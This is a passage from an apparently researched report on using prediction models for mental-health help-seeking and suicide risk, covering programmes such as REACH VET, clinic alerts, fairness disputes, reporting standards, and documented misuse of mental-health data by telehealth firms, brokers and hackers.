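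Predictions of crises can also go wrong in the other direction when care prompted by the model lowers the recorded risk, much as treatment did in the asthma example. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients who miss several appointments would have a crisis, and that a team uses a model's warnings to prevent half of these crises. The new records show 10 crises per 100 patients, and a model retrained on them will assign a lower risk to missed appointments. The patients then move down the list, the team stops calling them, and the crises return.

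The extra calls prompted by the model also enter the records. In the Birmingham model, an unplanned contact raised the predicted risk for about two weeks. If staff logged these calls as unplanned contacts, a patient could stay on the list partly because they had already been on it.

The same problem makes it harder to test a model that is already in use. Obermeyer and colleagues wanted to compare the scores with patients' later health, but the scores had also determined who got extra care. If that care had improved patients' health substantially, the tool would have seemed to overestimate the risk of those it selected. The researchers had to run several checks to rule out a large effect before relying on the comparison.

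Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. A service can still record which contacts a flag prompted, so that analysts can separate them later. If it has fewer places than eligible people, it can also fill some by lottery, which leaves a comparison group without reducing the number of people it helps. People who have never been in contact with a service can report an unmet need in regular population surveys, so planners can check whether a model's ranking of districts or groups is drifting away from what people there report.

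## What can the predictions responsibly be used for?

Which uses are responsible depends on what happens when a prediction is wrong, and to whom. If a helpline expects too few calls, some callers wait longer. If a hospital wrongly concludes that a patient is about to attempt suicide and detains them, that person loses their liberty. The table orders six uses by how much harm a mistake can do.

| Use | Who bears a mistake | What the use requires |
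|---|---|---|
| Staffing a helpline | Callers who wait, or a budget that pays for a quiet shift | An accurate forecast of totals |
| Placing clinics | People in the overlooked district, for years | A measure of need that includes people who never ask for help |
| Designing campaigns | The funder, and people sent to services that are already full | Evidence that the campaign changes what people do |
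| Offering help to a named person | Someone who gets an unwanted or alarming call | Evidence that the offer helps, and an easy way to decline |
| Ranking a waiting list | Whoever moves down the list, usually without knowing | Similar accuracy for every group, and a way to contest the ranking |
| Refusing or compelling care | The patient, sometimes irreversibly | Near certainty about one person |

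### Staffing, clinics and campaigns

Existing forecasts are good enough for staffing. The best model for the Dutch helpline 113 missed by about 19 chats a day. A manager who planned for the predicted number would be short of staff on about half of days. Making a person in crisis wait does more harm than having a quiet shift, so it makes sense to plan for more chats than predicted. If the errors follow a bell curve, staffing for 30 chats above the forecast would be enough on nine days in ten. The forecast needs only daily totals, so individual consent is not an issue. A manager also finds out within a day if the forecast was wrong.

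Estimates of regional need can help a planner choose where to run a larger survey, but they are too unreliable for deciding where to build a clinic, which may stay in a bad location for decades. They are much less reliable than forecasts of calls: the Canadian survey models were wrong by a factor of two in one health region, and on average they did no better than using the national rate for every region. Past service use is an even worse guide to where to build, because it favours districts that already have clinics.

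A model can suggest which beliefs a campaign should address, such as the self-stigma that predicted attitudes in Germany, but only an experiment can show whether addressing them works. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Literacy*, cite a randomised trial among university students in which a stigma-reduction programme made participants more willing to seek professional help. Willingness only partly predicts action, so a funder should also count how many people contact a service, and check beforehand that the service has room for them.

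### Can an explanation persuade someone to book a therapist?

Wang, Gao and colleagues ran two experiments in China to test whether explanations from an AI search tool would make people more likely to seek help. In the first, 168 young adults imagined having moderate depression and then moderate anxiety. For each case, they read a screenshot of the tool's analysis of the symptoms, and one group also saw an explanation. Everyone then went through a four-step simulated booking: saying whether they wanted to see a psychologist, choosing an online or in-person session, describing the problem and confirming the appointment. On a scale from 0 to 4, the group with explanations averaged 2.75 and the other group 2.18.

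The second experiment used the same cases with 178 people and a program that imitated a real search engine. The researchers also measured participants' mental health literacy, meaning the knowledge and beliefs that help people recognise and deal with mental disorders, and divided them at the median. Explanations made a difference only for the half with lower literacy:

| Average booking score (0 to 4) | Without explanation | With explanation |
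|---|---|---|
| Lower literacy | 1.93 | 2.69 |
| Higher literacy | 2.95 | 2.93 |

This would be a useful result if it held in real life, because people who know little about mental disorders are probably less likely to seek out a therapist on their own. But nobody in the experiments booked an appointment. The participants were not selected for being distressed, and they faced no fee, no waiting list and no risk that someone they knew would find out.

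The explanations also contained more than reasons for the analysis. The researchers had asked 12 people what information would motivate them to seek help, and their answers included how well treatment works, what it costs and whether it stays private. The researchers then prompted ChatGPT to cover how well the symptoms matched, how serious the condition was, how effective treatment is and how easy it is to get, including social support and privacy. A participant may have become more willing to book after learning that treatment works and is confidential, whatever they thought of the AI's reasoning. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a third group that read the same facts without any explanation of the analysis. ChatGPT also wrote the explanations after the analysis, so they may not describe how it produced the analysis.

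A more basic problem with the first experiment is that the participants who saw explanations were 27.5 years old on average, and the others were 22.4. Random assignment of 168 people would practically never produce a gap that large. It doesn't seem to be a misprint, because the two groups' figures together give the average age and spread reported for the whole sample. The researchers checked whether gender and occupation were related to booking, but don't report checking age. The first experiment therefore can't show that the explanations caused the difference in booking. In the second, the participants with explanations were only about a year older, so its results are more credible.

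In both experiments, participants read a definition of explainable AI and rated how explainable the tool was before they reached the booking, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Wang, Gao and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can make vulnerable people more anxious, and can make an AI's advice more persuasive even when it is wrong. The experiments give a search company a reason to add reliable facts about treatment to its answers, which costs little, but researchers would have to count real appointments to show that this brings people into care.

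### Offering help to a named person: REACH VET

Predicting who needs an offer of help is worthwhile only when the offer is too expensive to make to everyone. For example, a service needs a model if its staff have to phone each person, but not if it can email a link to all its patients.

The best-documented programme of this kind is REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run since 2017. Every month, a model estimates the suicide risk of everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years and identifies the 0.1% with the highest scores at each facility, more than 6,000 people in total. The original model was a logistic regression with 61 features, including recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, diagnoses and medication, while an earlier version had 381. According to slides by a VA scientist for the research society ISCTM, the developers chose the 61 features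 using an elastic net.

A coordinator at each facility sees the list and alerts the patients' clinicians, who review their care, contact them and may draw up a safety plan with them. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that these conversations have no script. Matthew Miller, who leads suicide prevention at VA, said that staff typically tell veterans that they are at elevated risk, offer resources and ask for their views. His example didn't include a reason for the risk, and some of the model's reasons, such as being divorced and male, would be of little use to a veteran because he couldn't act on them.

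McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, tested whether the programme helped. They could not simply compare veterans before and after the model had picked them out, because some would have improved anyway, like the patients on the Birmingham lists. The researchers therefore applied the model to old records to find out whom it would have picked before the programme existed. They also followed people just below the threshold, in the next 0.2%, who did not get the outreach. For each group, they compared the share with a documented suicide attempt in the six months before and after identification:

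| Change in the share with a documented attempt | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Attempts fell in all four groups, but the top group's advantage over the next group was 2 percentage points larger once the programme was running. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, which VA officials and news reports usually quote as a 5% reduction. Age and sex differed little between the groups, so it is hard to see why this adjustment would more than double the estimate. The form of the statistical model may be partly responsible, and 2 points is the safer figure.

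The programme's other effects were also modest. Veterans in it kept an average of 0.31 more outpatient appointments over six months, or about one extra appointment for every three people. They had 8 fewer psychiatric admissions and 3 fewer days with an emergency visit per 100 people. Among those without a recent safety plan, the share who got one rose by 8 percentage points. The evidence is strongest for appointments, because the groups already had slightly different trends in the other outcomes before the model identified them.

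Outreach also started slowly. Staff reached 32% of the people on the list in March 2017 and 61% by December 2018. Coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach veterans who didn't respond.

### No measurable effect on deaths

Neither evaluation of REACH VET found an effect on suicides. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed veterans for up to two years, with 266,246 observations. At 24 months, the estimated suicide rate was 8% lower with the programme than without it, but the data were compatible with anything from 32% lower to 24% higher. At 6 and 12 months, the estimates pointed towards more suicides, again with wide margins. The researchers calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over 12 months,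 so the programme may still save some lives.

Part of the explanation is that the model misses nearly everyone who dies by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the original model to five months of 2018. On average, 179 VA patients died by suicide within 30 days, and only 3.4 of them were among the 6,276 people with the highest scores. The model did much better when suicide attempts were also counted. About 5% of the people it flagged attempted suicide or died by suicide within the month, and it caught 14.5% of all such events. The programme was already running in 2018 and may have prevented a few cases, but probably not enough to change these results much.

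These results suggest that REACH VET is better suited to preventing attempts than deaths. Dent and colleagues note that people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often male and use more lethal methods than those who survive an attempt. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who refined the model, told Government Executive that VA could reach three times as many people who go on to die, for the same money, by applying a different model to recently hospitalised veterans. The proposal relies on his own unfinished research, but it shows that the choice of whom to score can matter as much as the model.

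Offering help can be justified even when nearly everyone who receives it would have survived without it. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that REACH VET identified veterans whom other screening had not. In the Birmingham trial, by contrast, staff were already managing the risk of most patients on the list. A clinician's phone call does most people little harm, and the evidence suggests that it leads some to keep more appointments.

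The programme can't reach veterans who don't use VA care, because the model has no records for them. According to the American Legion (2026), a veterans' organisation, more than 60% of veterans who die by suicide had not been in VA care in the previous two years. KTVU's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that, in the latest figures, the suicide rate fell among veterans enrolled in VA care and rose among other veterans. This is only weak evidence that VA care prevents suicides, because people who enrol may differ from those who don't, and it is no evidence about REACH VET.

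VA does not rely on individual consent for this kind of use. It classed both evaluations as part of its operations rather than research, and the first was exempt from informed consent. At a U.S. House hearing in September 2025, a member asked how VA tells veterans about AI that works in the background. VA's chief AI officer replied that the department relies on publishing its AI strategy and a list of its AI uses. Few veterans are likely to read either. Telling patients about the model when they register, and letting them opt out of the calls, would cost little and would respect the wishes of people who don't want them.

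### Which veterans did the model favour?

*V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (The Markup, 2024) reports an investigation by the Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, which found that being a divorced or widowed man raised a veteran's score, while no group of women got a similar increase. The model treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mostly affect women. It also left out military sexual trauma, which about one in three women and one in 50 men report to VA. The suicide rate among women veterans rose by 24% between 2020 and 2021, about four times the increase among men.

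Miller replied that the developers had considered military sexual trauma, but that it was not among the strongest predictors. In Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), a VA official denied that the tool prioritised men but confirmed that being male raised the score. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans objected that trauma is underreported, which would make it look less predictive than it is.

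Both sides had a point. Men have a higher suicide rate than women, so an accurate model of suicide deaths will give men higher scores on average. Military sexual trauma may have dropped out of the model because other features, such as diagnoses or past attempts, already provided the same information. Women made up 7% of the people on the list in 2017 and 2018, but that alone doesn't show that the model underestimated their risk. Testing for that would require comparing the suicide rates of women and men with the same score. VA says it tested the model for fairness across groups, but it declined to give the Fuller Project data on the veterans on the list.

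Much of the dispute was about what the model should predict. VA had trained it to predict deaths, while the programme's measurable benefit was fewer attempts. Men make up a larger share of people who die than of people who survive an attempt, so a model trained on attempts would probably have picked out more women. Harris and colleagues suggest training on deaths and attempts together, but to improve accuracy rather than fairness.

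VA launched REACH VET 2.0 in 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, and no longer uses race and ethnicity. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the developers combined several models, using 650 features and data from 2016 to 2019 on more than 7 million veterans. The laboratory reports that the new version finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups.

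The revision made the model harder to interpret. Journalists could object to the extra weight for divorced men because it appeared in a list of 61 features. With 650 features and several models combined, a similar pattern could arise from interactions that no list would show, so outsiders would need regular figures on who is selected and what happens to them. The extra complexity also needs to be justified by better predictions. *Predictive Modeling of Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (2026) compared complex models with the total score from a two-question depression screen for predicting suicidal thoughts, and cautions against the complex ones where simple alternatives do about as well. The two evaluations of outcomes used data from before 2022, so they don't measure the effects of version 2.0.

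### Alerts during a clinic visit

A model can also prompt a clinician to ask a question while the patient is in the room, which is less intrusive than an unexpected phone call. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics, which did not screen all patients for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, a model estimated their chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the estimate was 2% or more, as it was in 596 of 7,732 visits, the system randomly chose between a pop-up window and a small notice in the patient's record.

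Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those with the quiet notice, and documented an assessment in 22% and 4%. In the previous year, without alerts, they documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits. The quiet notice therefore did not increase documented assessments, and it may be a mistake to choose it just because it annoys clinicians less.

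The trial could not show whether the assessments protected anyone, because neither group had any recorded suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts in the following 30 days. The average predicted risk was just over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts may be missing from the medical centre's records, but it is unlikely that all 19 are. The model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics several times over, and the pop-ups often led clinicians to question people who were in little danger.

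Such questions take time, even if they do no harm. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* notes that the workload depends on the alert threshold, how staff handle repeated alerts for the same patient, and how many of the flagged patients they already knew to be at risk. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* describes a trial that could provide more evidence on whether such models help. Three health systems plan to introduce a suicide-risk model for behavioural-health patients in stages and in random order, so the clinics still waiting serve as the comparison.

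### Students and campus data

A model could use universities' records of attendance, library visits and course website logins to choose students for a welfare call. The case for this is weaker than for REACH VET, because a hospital record may contain a past suicide attempt, while a missed lecture may be due to depression, a part-time job or a dull lecturer. Even the much richer phone data from Dartmouth gave only modest accuracy without a separate model for each student.

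Identifying the right students would also not ensure that they use counselling. Most students in the trial at four American universities never logged in to the counselling they were offered, so if a university improved its list but left the offer unchanged, most of the students on the list might still not use it.

Asking students whether they want treatment is simpler and more respectful than inferring it from attendance data. Rackoff and Newman's single question about interest in treatment did nearly as well as their full model, and a student who answers it knows what the university will learn. A university that still wants to use attendance data could include only students who opt in, keep the scores from anyone who marks their work, and phone a random half of the students the model flags. After a term, it would know whether the calls led more students to counselling and how students felt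 about being called.

### Waiting lists and compulsory care

The uses so far offer extra help to people with high scores. Ranking a waiting list also makes people with low scores wait longer, so the model must identify low risk accurately too. A model can be quite good at finding people at high risk and still provide almost no information about everyone else. In Harris and colleagues' data, the monthly suicide rate was 2.85 per 100,000 for all VA patients and about 2.80 for those outside the top 0.1% of predicted risk. Being outside that group therefore lowers a patient's estimated risk by only about 2%, which is too little to justify a longer wait.

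Broader rankings do better but not well enough. With the English tool MaST, a substantial share of crises occurred among patients with lower scores. A service could reasonably use such a ranking to decide whose file a clinician reads first, as long as the clinician sets the priority and everyone on the list is reviewed within a fixed time. The service would also have to check whether patients in different groups with the same score have the same need, because most of these models learn from past service use rather than need.

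No existing model comes close to justifying refusing or compelling care. If VA had detained everyone on the REACH VET list for a month, it would have detained about 1,850 people for each one who would otherwise have died by suicide. Better modelling could not solve this, because even if all 179 people who died that month had been on the list, 97 of every 100 people detained would have survived anyway. The threat of detention would also discourage people from telling a doctor about suicidal thoughts, which would defeat the purpose of help-seeking research. A low score is an equally bad reason to turn away someone who asks for help, since the request itself is better evidence of need than most of the model's inputs.

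### What developers should report before anyone uses a model

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. It tells researchers what to report and sets no minimum accuracy, so a complete report can describe a bad model. But several of the problems in this field would have been easier to notice if developers had covered its items fully:

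| What TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to report | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| Who is meant to use the model, and for what | An American hospital used a tool that predicted costs to choose patients who needed extra care |
| Where the data came from, their dates, and how the researchers divided them for training and testing | The study of One Psychology does not mention splitting its data by date |
| Calibration, meaning whether predicted probabilities match what happens | The Vanderbilt model predicted about 19 suicide attempts, and the records showed none |
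| Accuracy in different groups of people | The Birmingham model ranked Black patients less accurately than white patients |
| How users should handle missing or poor data | The same model did badly for patients with no recent entries in their records |
| Whether patients or the public took part in the work | Veterans' groups were still pressing VA to include military sexual trauma seven years after REACH VET began |

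The checklist covers the model, but a service also needs to know what happens when staff act on its predictions. For that stage, there are separate guidelines, DECIDE-AI for small early studies of AI tools in live clinical use and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials. A service can also run a model silently first, calculating the scores without showing them to anyone and later comparing them with what happened. Walsh and colleagues did this before their trial, but the model still seems to have overestimated the risk of neurology patients. The silent run should therefore take place in the clinics that will use the model, and last long enough to record a reasonable number of the events it predicts. Suicide is so rare that a single clinic would never record enough cases, so it would have to pool its results with others or test the model on a more common outcome, such as suicide attempts.

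## How can the data and the predictions be misused?

Most documented misuse involves the data rather than the predictions. Therapy companies have passed customers' details to advertisers, brokers have sold lists of people with mental-health conditions, and hackers have stolen patient records. Advertisers have also used a kind of prediction to find people who resemble those already in therapy. There is much less evidence that insurers, employers, universities or police use predictions of help-seeking, although each would have a reason to.

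### Posts written for a counsellor

Liu and colleagues trained their forecasting model on posts scraped from the counselling site One Psychology. Researchers who scrape posts usually argue that the posts are public, the writers are anonymous and the study reports only totals. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on anonymity. They noted that studies tracking people's mental state on Facebook and Twitter without consent had raised ethical concerns, and argued that an anonymous community avoids the problem. Their closing statements cover data access, funding and conflicts of interest, but not consent or ethical review.

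The main objection is that anonymity isn't a substitute for consent. Someone who describes suicidal thoughts on such a site wants a counsellor to answer. They accept that other visitors can read the post, but they may not expect a stranger to copy it into a dataset, label it by type of problem and keep it after they delete the original.

Someone could also identify the author of an anonymous post. The site let people add their age, gender and the duration of their problem, and each post is dated. Someone might search 50,000 posts for a colleague, a 27-year-old teacher who has just left her husband. If 1 post in 20 comes from a 27-year-old, three quarters of those come from women, 1 in 25 of those comes from a teacher, and 1 in 20 of those mentions a separation, about four posts remain. The searcher could probably pick out hers from what she has said about the past month.

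The study also had little need for the text of the posts, which is the sensitive part of the data. At best, the models that used the text had an average error less than a fifth of a post a day lower than the forecasting tool Prophet on its own. Prophet needed only the number of posts per day, which the site could have supplied without releasing anyone's words. The case for using the text is stronger in a study like that of Geng and colleagues, who wanted to know which posts get a professional reply. Even then, a platform could ask people, when they post, whether researchers may use what they write.

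### From a therapy questionnaire to an advertiser

BetterHelp, an American online counselling company, asked new customers whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication. It promised to keep the answers private. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, accused it of breaking that promise by sharing email addresses, IP addresses and information from the questionnaire with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising.

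One use of the data was a form of help-seeking prediction:

1. BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of customers, along with the fact that they had been in therapy before.
2. Facebook looked for other people who were similar to them.
3. Those people saw advertisements for BetterHelp.

In prediction-model terms, the target was past therapy and the features were whatever Facebook knew about its users. The people who saw the advertisements had told BetterHelp nothing about their health. The FTC says this targeting helped bring in tens of thousands of paying customers and millions of dollars. An advertisement for counselling may well help someone who needs it, but BetterHelp put no limits on what the platforms did with the data, so Facebook and others could use them for their own research and advertising.

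BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds, and the FTC later made the order final. According to Fortune (2023), the company said that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing and that its behaviour was standard for the industry. Following industry practice is a poor defence, but later cases suggest that the company's claim about the industry was partly true.

Cerebral, which provides online mental-health treatment, sent data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok, according to a 2024 complaint described by the FTC. The data included names, prescription histories and insurance details. Cerebral also mailed promotional postcards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnosis, and left former employees with access to medical records for months. In its *Notice to Consumers*, Cerebral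 acknowledged that it shared users' information without permission between October 2019 and March 2023.

Much of this sharing happened through tracking pixels, pieces of code that report visitors' actions on a website to an advertising company. If the page is a questionnaire about anxiety and depression, a report that someone completed it is information about their health. A company that installs a pixel can therefore share health information without deciding to send anyone a medical record.

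In the most recent case, which is still in court, the FTC, Utah and Los Angeles County sued Hims & Hers in July 2026. The company sells prescription treatments online, including some for anxiety and depression. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company gave customer lists to Snap and used tracking code from Meta and 13 other advertising firms while promising privacy. Much of the detail about what the firms received is redacted in the public version. ABC News' *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?* (2026) reports that Hims disputes the claims and calls them an attempt to generate headlines. The article also counts more than half a dozen similar FTC cases in recent years.

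### Crisis conversations and customer service

Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people in distress by text message, provided its for-profit spinoff Loris with anonymised data from these conversations. Loris built software to help customer-service staff recognise how customers feel, and advertised that the software was based on nearly 200 million messages. The charity owned part of Loris, which had promised it a share of revenue, according to Boing Boing's *Suicide crisis hotline shares caller data with for-profit spinoff* (2022).

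After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, Crisis Text Line ended it within days and asked Loris to delete the data. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports the charity's defence that it had removed all identifying information, that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, and that everyone who texted received the terms of service in an automatic reply and consented to them. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, accepted that this might count as legal consent but doubted that it was meaningful. A person in crisis is unlikely to read a privacy policy, and refusing the terms would mean giving up the help.

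The case raises a problem of consent even though no one has shown that Loris or anyone else identified a texter. EPIC (2022), an American privacy organisation, had supported the charity's efforts to give academic researchers scrubbed data, but it objected to the commercial use however well the messages were scrubbed. On this view, the harm comes from using the conversations for something unrelated to the help people had asked for. The charity's own use of the data to find the texters at greatest risk is easier to justify, because it serves the people who supplied the data.

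### Lists of people with depression

Data brokers collect personal information and sell it to companies that have no relationship with the people it describes. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans’ Mental Health Data*, Kim (2023) contacted 37 brokers, introduced herself as a researcher and asked what mental-health data she could buy. Of the 26 that responded, 11 were willing to sell it. One advertised the names and postal addresses of people with depression, bipolar disorder, panic disorder and other conditions. It was willing to sell her data on people with depression and anxiety for her budget of $2,500.

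All ten brokers that stayed in contact asked what the data were for, but Kim found no sign that they generally checked her answers. One told her she could use the data freely as long as she didn't contact the people in them. Others were more careful. One implied that it held records of identified patients but offered only anonymous totals, citing concerns about health-privacy law. Prices ranged from 6 cents a record for a large order to $100,000 for a year's access. Kim recorded what the brokers offered and how accurate they said it was, so some people on such lists may not have the conditions named.

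The trade in health data has continued. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) concerns Datamasters, a Texas company that resold lists of people by health condition. Its catalogue listed 133,142 postal addresses under addiction and 435,245 under Alzheimer's disease. It also advertised 3,370 "Consumer Predictor Models" that predicted what people would buy, including a group for health purchases. A customer could buy its whole American consumer database of 219 million records for $9,500.

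Datamasters first told the agency that it did no business in California. Investigators then confronted it with a spreadsheet from its own website that listed more than 200,000 Californian students. The company had to delete its data on Californians and paid a $45,000 fine for failing to register as a data broker, so the case does not establish that selling the lists was itself illegal.

### Stolen records

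Theft exposes people even when a provider keeps its promises. In the worst known case in psychotherapy, a criminal who had stolen the patient database of the Finnish provider Vaastamo demanded a ransom in 2020. When the company refused, the notes of more than 33,000 patients were exposed. The criminal also demanded money from patients directly.

On 2 December 2026, hackers wrote to patients of LifeStance Health, an American therapy and psychiatry provider. SafeinAI's *LifeStance Health patients* (2026) reports that the company traced the theft to an outside vendor and had found no sign that the hackers reached its health records. The stolen data appeared to include names, phone numbers and email addresses, and other items were still under review. This contact list is more sensitive than most companies' lists because it identifies people as patients of a mental-health provider.

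A breach of NYC Health + Hospitals, the city's public hospital system, also came through a vendor and affected at least 1.8 million people. SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen from NYC Health + Hospitals* (2026) describes hackers' screenshots that appear to show mental-health diagnoses. The hospital system has not confirmed the hackers' claim of 12 million stolen records.

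A research team that combines clinical notes, survey answers and phone data to improve its predictions also creates a target for data thieves. Each added source makes a theft more harmful, even if that source barely improves the model.

### What a prediction is worth, and to whom

Inferred health data, such as a score for the chance that someone will seek therapy, can be valuable to people who have no interest in providing care. Kim notes that earlier investigations had found brokers selling personal data to police, health insurers and even scammers. Those reports concern personal data in general, so the evidence for each use varies:

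| Who | What they could gain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | New customers for therapy, medication or supposed cures | Documented in the FTC's case against BetterHelp |
| Insurers | Avoiding people who are likely to need expensive care, or charging them more | Purchases of personal data documented; use of help-seeking predictions feared |
| Employers | Avoiding applicants who might take sick leave | Feared |
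| Universities | Avoiding a crisis on campus by pressing a student to leave | Feared |
| Police | Choosing whom to watch, or preparing for a call to an address | Purchases of personal data documented; use of help-seeking predictions feared |
| Criminals | Victims for extortion and fraud | Documented for stolen records and brokers' lists |

Inaccurate predictions can still be misused in these ways. Suppose an advertiser buys 10,000 records at 20 cents each, one of the prices quoted to Kim, and 20 of the people sign up for ten weeks of counselling at $60 a week. The advertiser has spent $2,000 on data and taken in $12,000, although only one person in 500 signed up. A list that inaccurate would be useless to a clinic. An insurer can also profit from weak predictions, because its errors about individuals tend to cancel out over many customers.

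A wrong prediction does little harm to an employer with plenty of applicants, but the person rejected loses a job. In the example from the first section, a model flagged 200 of 1,000 students, and 70 of them went to counselling. An employer who rejected all 200 would turn away 130 people who never used the service and penalise the other 70 for seeking help. None of them could correct a mistake, since they wouldn't know that the score existed.

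Some of the feared misuses only involve using the same data or predictions for a different purpose. A university could compile a list of students for welfare calls and later use it to decide who may stay in student housing. Rodolfa and colleagues ranked people in Kansas by their chance of returning to jail so that a crisis team could offer them help. A police force could use the same ranking to decide whom to stop. More stops would probably lead to more arrests, which would make the model look accurate.

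### What an explanation can give away

An explanation can reveal the data behind a prediction to someone who was only supposed to see the result. With a weighted sum of uncorrelated features, anyone who knows the weight and the average can work backwards from a SHAP value to the person's answer:

person's value = average + SHAP value / weight

Suppose a manager sees that depression added 0.16 to an employee's predicted score. If the manager knows that the weight is 0.02 and the average is 10, they can calculate that the employee scored 10 + 0.16 / 0.02 = 18 on the depression questionnaire. Researchers often publish the weights and averages of readable models, which makes the models easy to check but also makes it easy to work out people's questionnaire scores from the explanations.

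Complex models offer only limited protection against attempts to recover private data. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM and could reconstruct most of the private inputs from the Shapley values, even without other data about the people concerned.

Explanations in words can disclose personal information even more directly. Ahmed and colleagues generated texts for clinicians that drew on patients' characteristics, so anyone who received one by mistake could read part of a patient's record. An explanation can also expose people who took no part in the study. Sonna and colleagues' explanation for one technology worker included a family history of mental illness, which is information about the worker's relatives.

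Model explanations can also reveal who was in the training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) tested whether an attacker who already has a person's data could use a model's explanation to tell if that person was in the training data. Models often respond differently to examples they were trained on than to new ones, for instance with more certain predictions. This difference was often visible in explanations based on how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. Explanations computed by altering the inputs and observing the predictions were harder to exploit.

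Just learning that someone was in a dataset can reveal their mental-health history. The Birmingham model was trained only on patients with at least two psychiatric crises, and everyone in Donnelly and colleagues' sample had seriously considered suicide.

Both studies describe attacks by researchers, and none of the misuse documented above required such sophisticated methods. The attacker in the second study must also already know a great deal about the person. For now, careless vendors and tracking pixels pose a greater risk to a service. The risk from these attacks grows if the service gives explanations to anyone who sends a query, because an attacker can then send thousands. Giving only the two or three main reasons for a prediction, without numbers, reveals less but makes the explanation less useful to a patient who wants to contest the prediction.

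### Does fear of exposure keep people from seeking help?

WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asks whether people would keep texting if the first reply told them their conversation would help a subsidiary build customer-service tools. The essay has no data on this, but surveys, an experiment and search records provide related evidence.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2015 review by Clement, Schauman and colleagues, *What is the impact of mental health-related stigma on help-seeking?*, which combined 144 studies with about 90,000 participants. People who perceived or felt more stigma were slightly less likely to seek help. Stigma ranked fourth among the barriers people named, and the stigma-related barrier they reported most often was concern about others finding out. Stigma was a stronger deterrent for some groups, including men, young people, ethnic minorities,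 and people in the military and health professions. Most of the studies concern family, colleagues and employers learning of a problem, rather than companies or algorithms.

An older experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information and seek future health care*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 Californian adolescents to listen to a recorded visit to a doctor who either did or did not promise confidentiality. Of those who heard the promise, 67% said they would return to such a doctor, compared with 53% of the others. Those who heard the promise were also more willing to discuss sensitive subjects, including mental health. However, the study measured intentions toward an imaginary doctor, and intentions are an unreliable guide to what people do.

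In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) compared Google searches in 11 countries before and after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Searches for sensitive terms fell, and in countries allied with the United States, part of the drop was in searches about health. Knowing that someone might be watching was apparently enough to deter people, even though no one had threatened them for looking up an illness. But a search is a much smaller step than asking a counsellor for help, and someone who doesn't search may still see a doctor.

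These studies make it likely that fear of exposure deters some people, probably a minority. They provide little evidence of how many people avoid care because of prediction models in particular. Most people have never heard of such models, and some who fear exposure may turn to another source of help, such as a chatbot, which may feel more private than it is. Evaluations of REACH VET, the US veterans' programme, can't provide that number either. They followed veterans who were already VA patients, so they could not count anyone who avoided VA care because it scores its patients.

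If people avoid counselling because their visits feed a model, the model changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Suppose 100 of a university's 1,000 students would see a counsellor this year. The university announces that it will use counselling visits to calculate risk scores, and 15 of the 100 decide not to go. Recorded demand then falls by 15%, although the students are just as distressed as before. If most of the 15 are medical students who worry about their careers, a model retrained on these records will predict less demand from medical students. SHAP will attribute the lower prediction to their field of study, because no feature records that worry.

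A university can check whether the scores are driving students away from services by surveying students anonymously about distress and service use before and after it announces the scores. If distress stays the same while visits fall, the scores may be the cause. The university could also introduce and announce the scores in randomly chosen faculties first, then compare visits by students there with visits by students in the other faculties.

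## Which laws and technical safeguards protect the people in the data?

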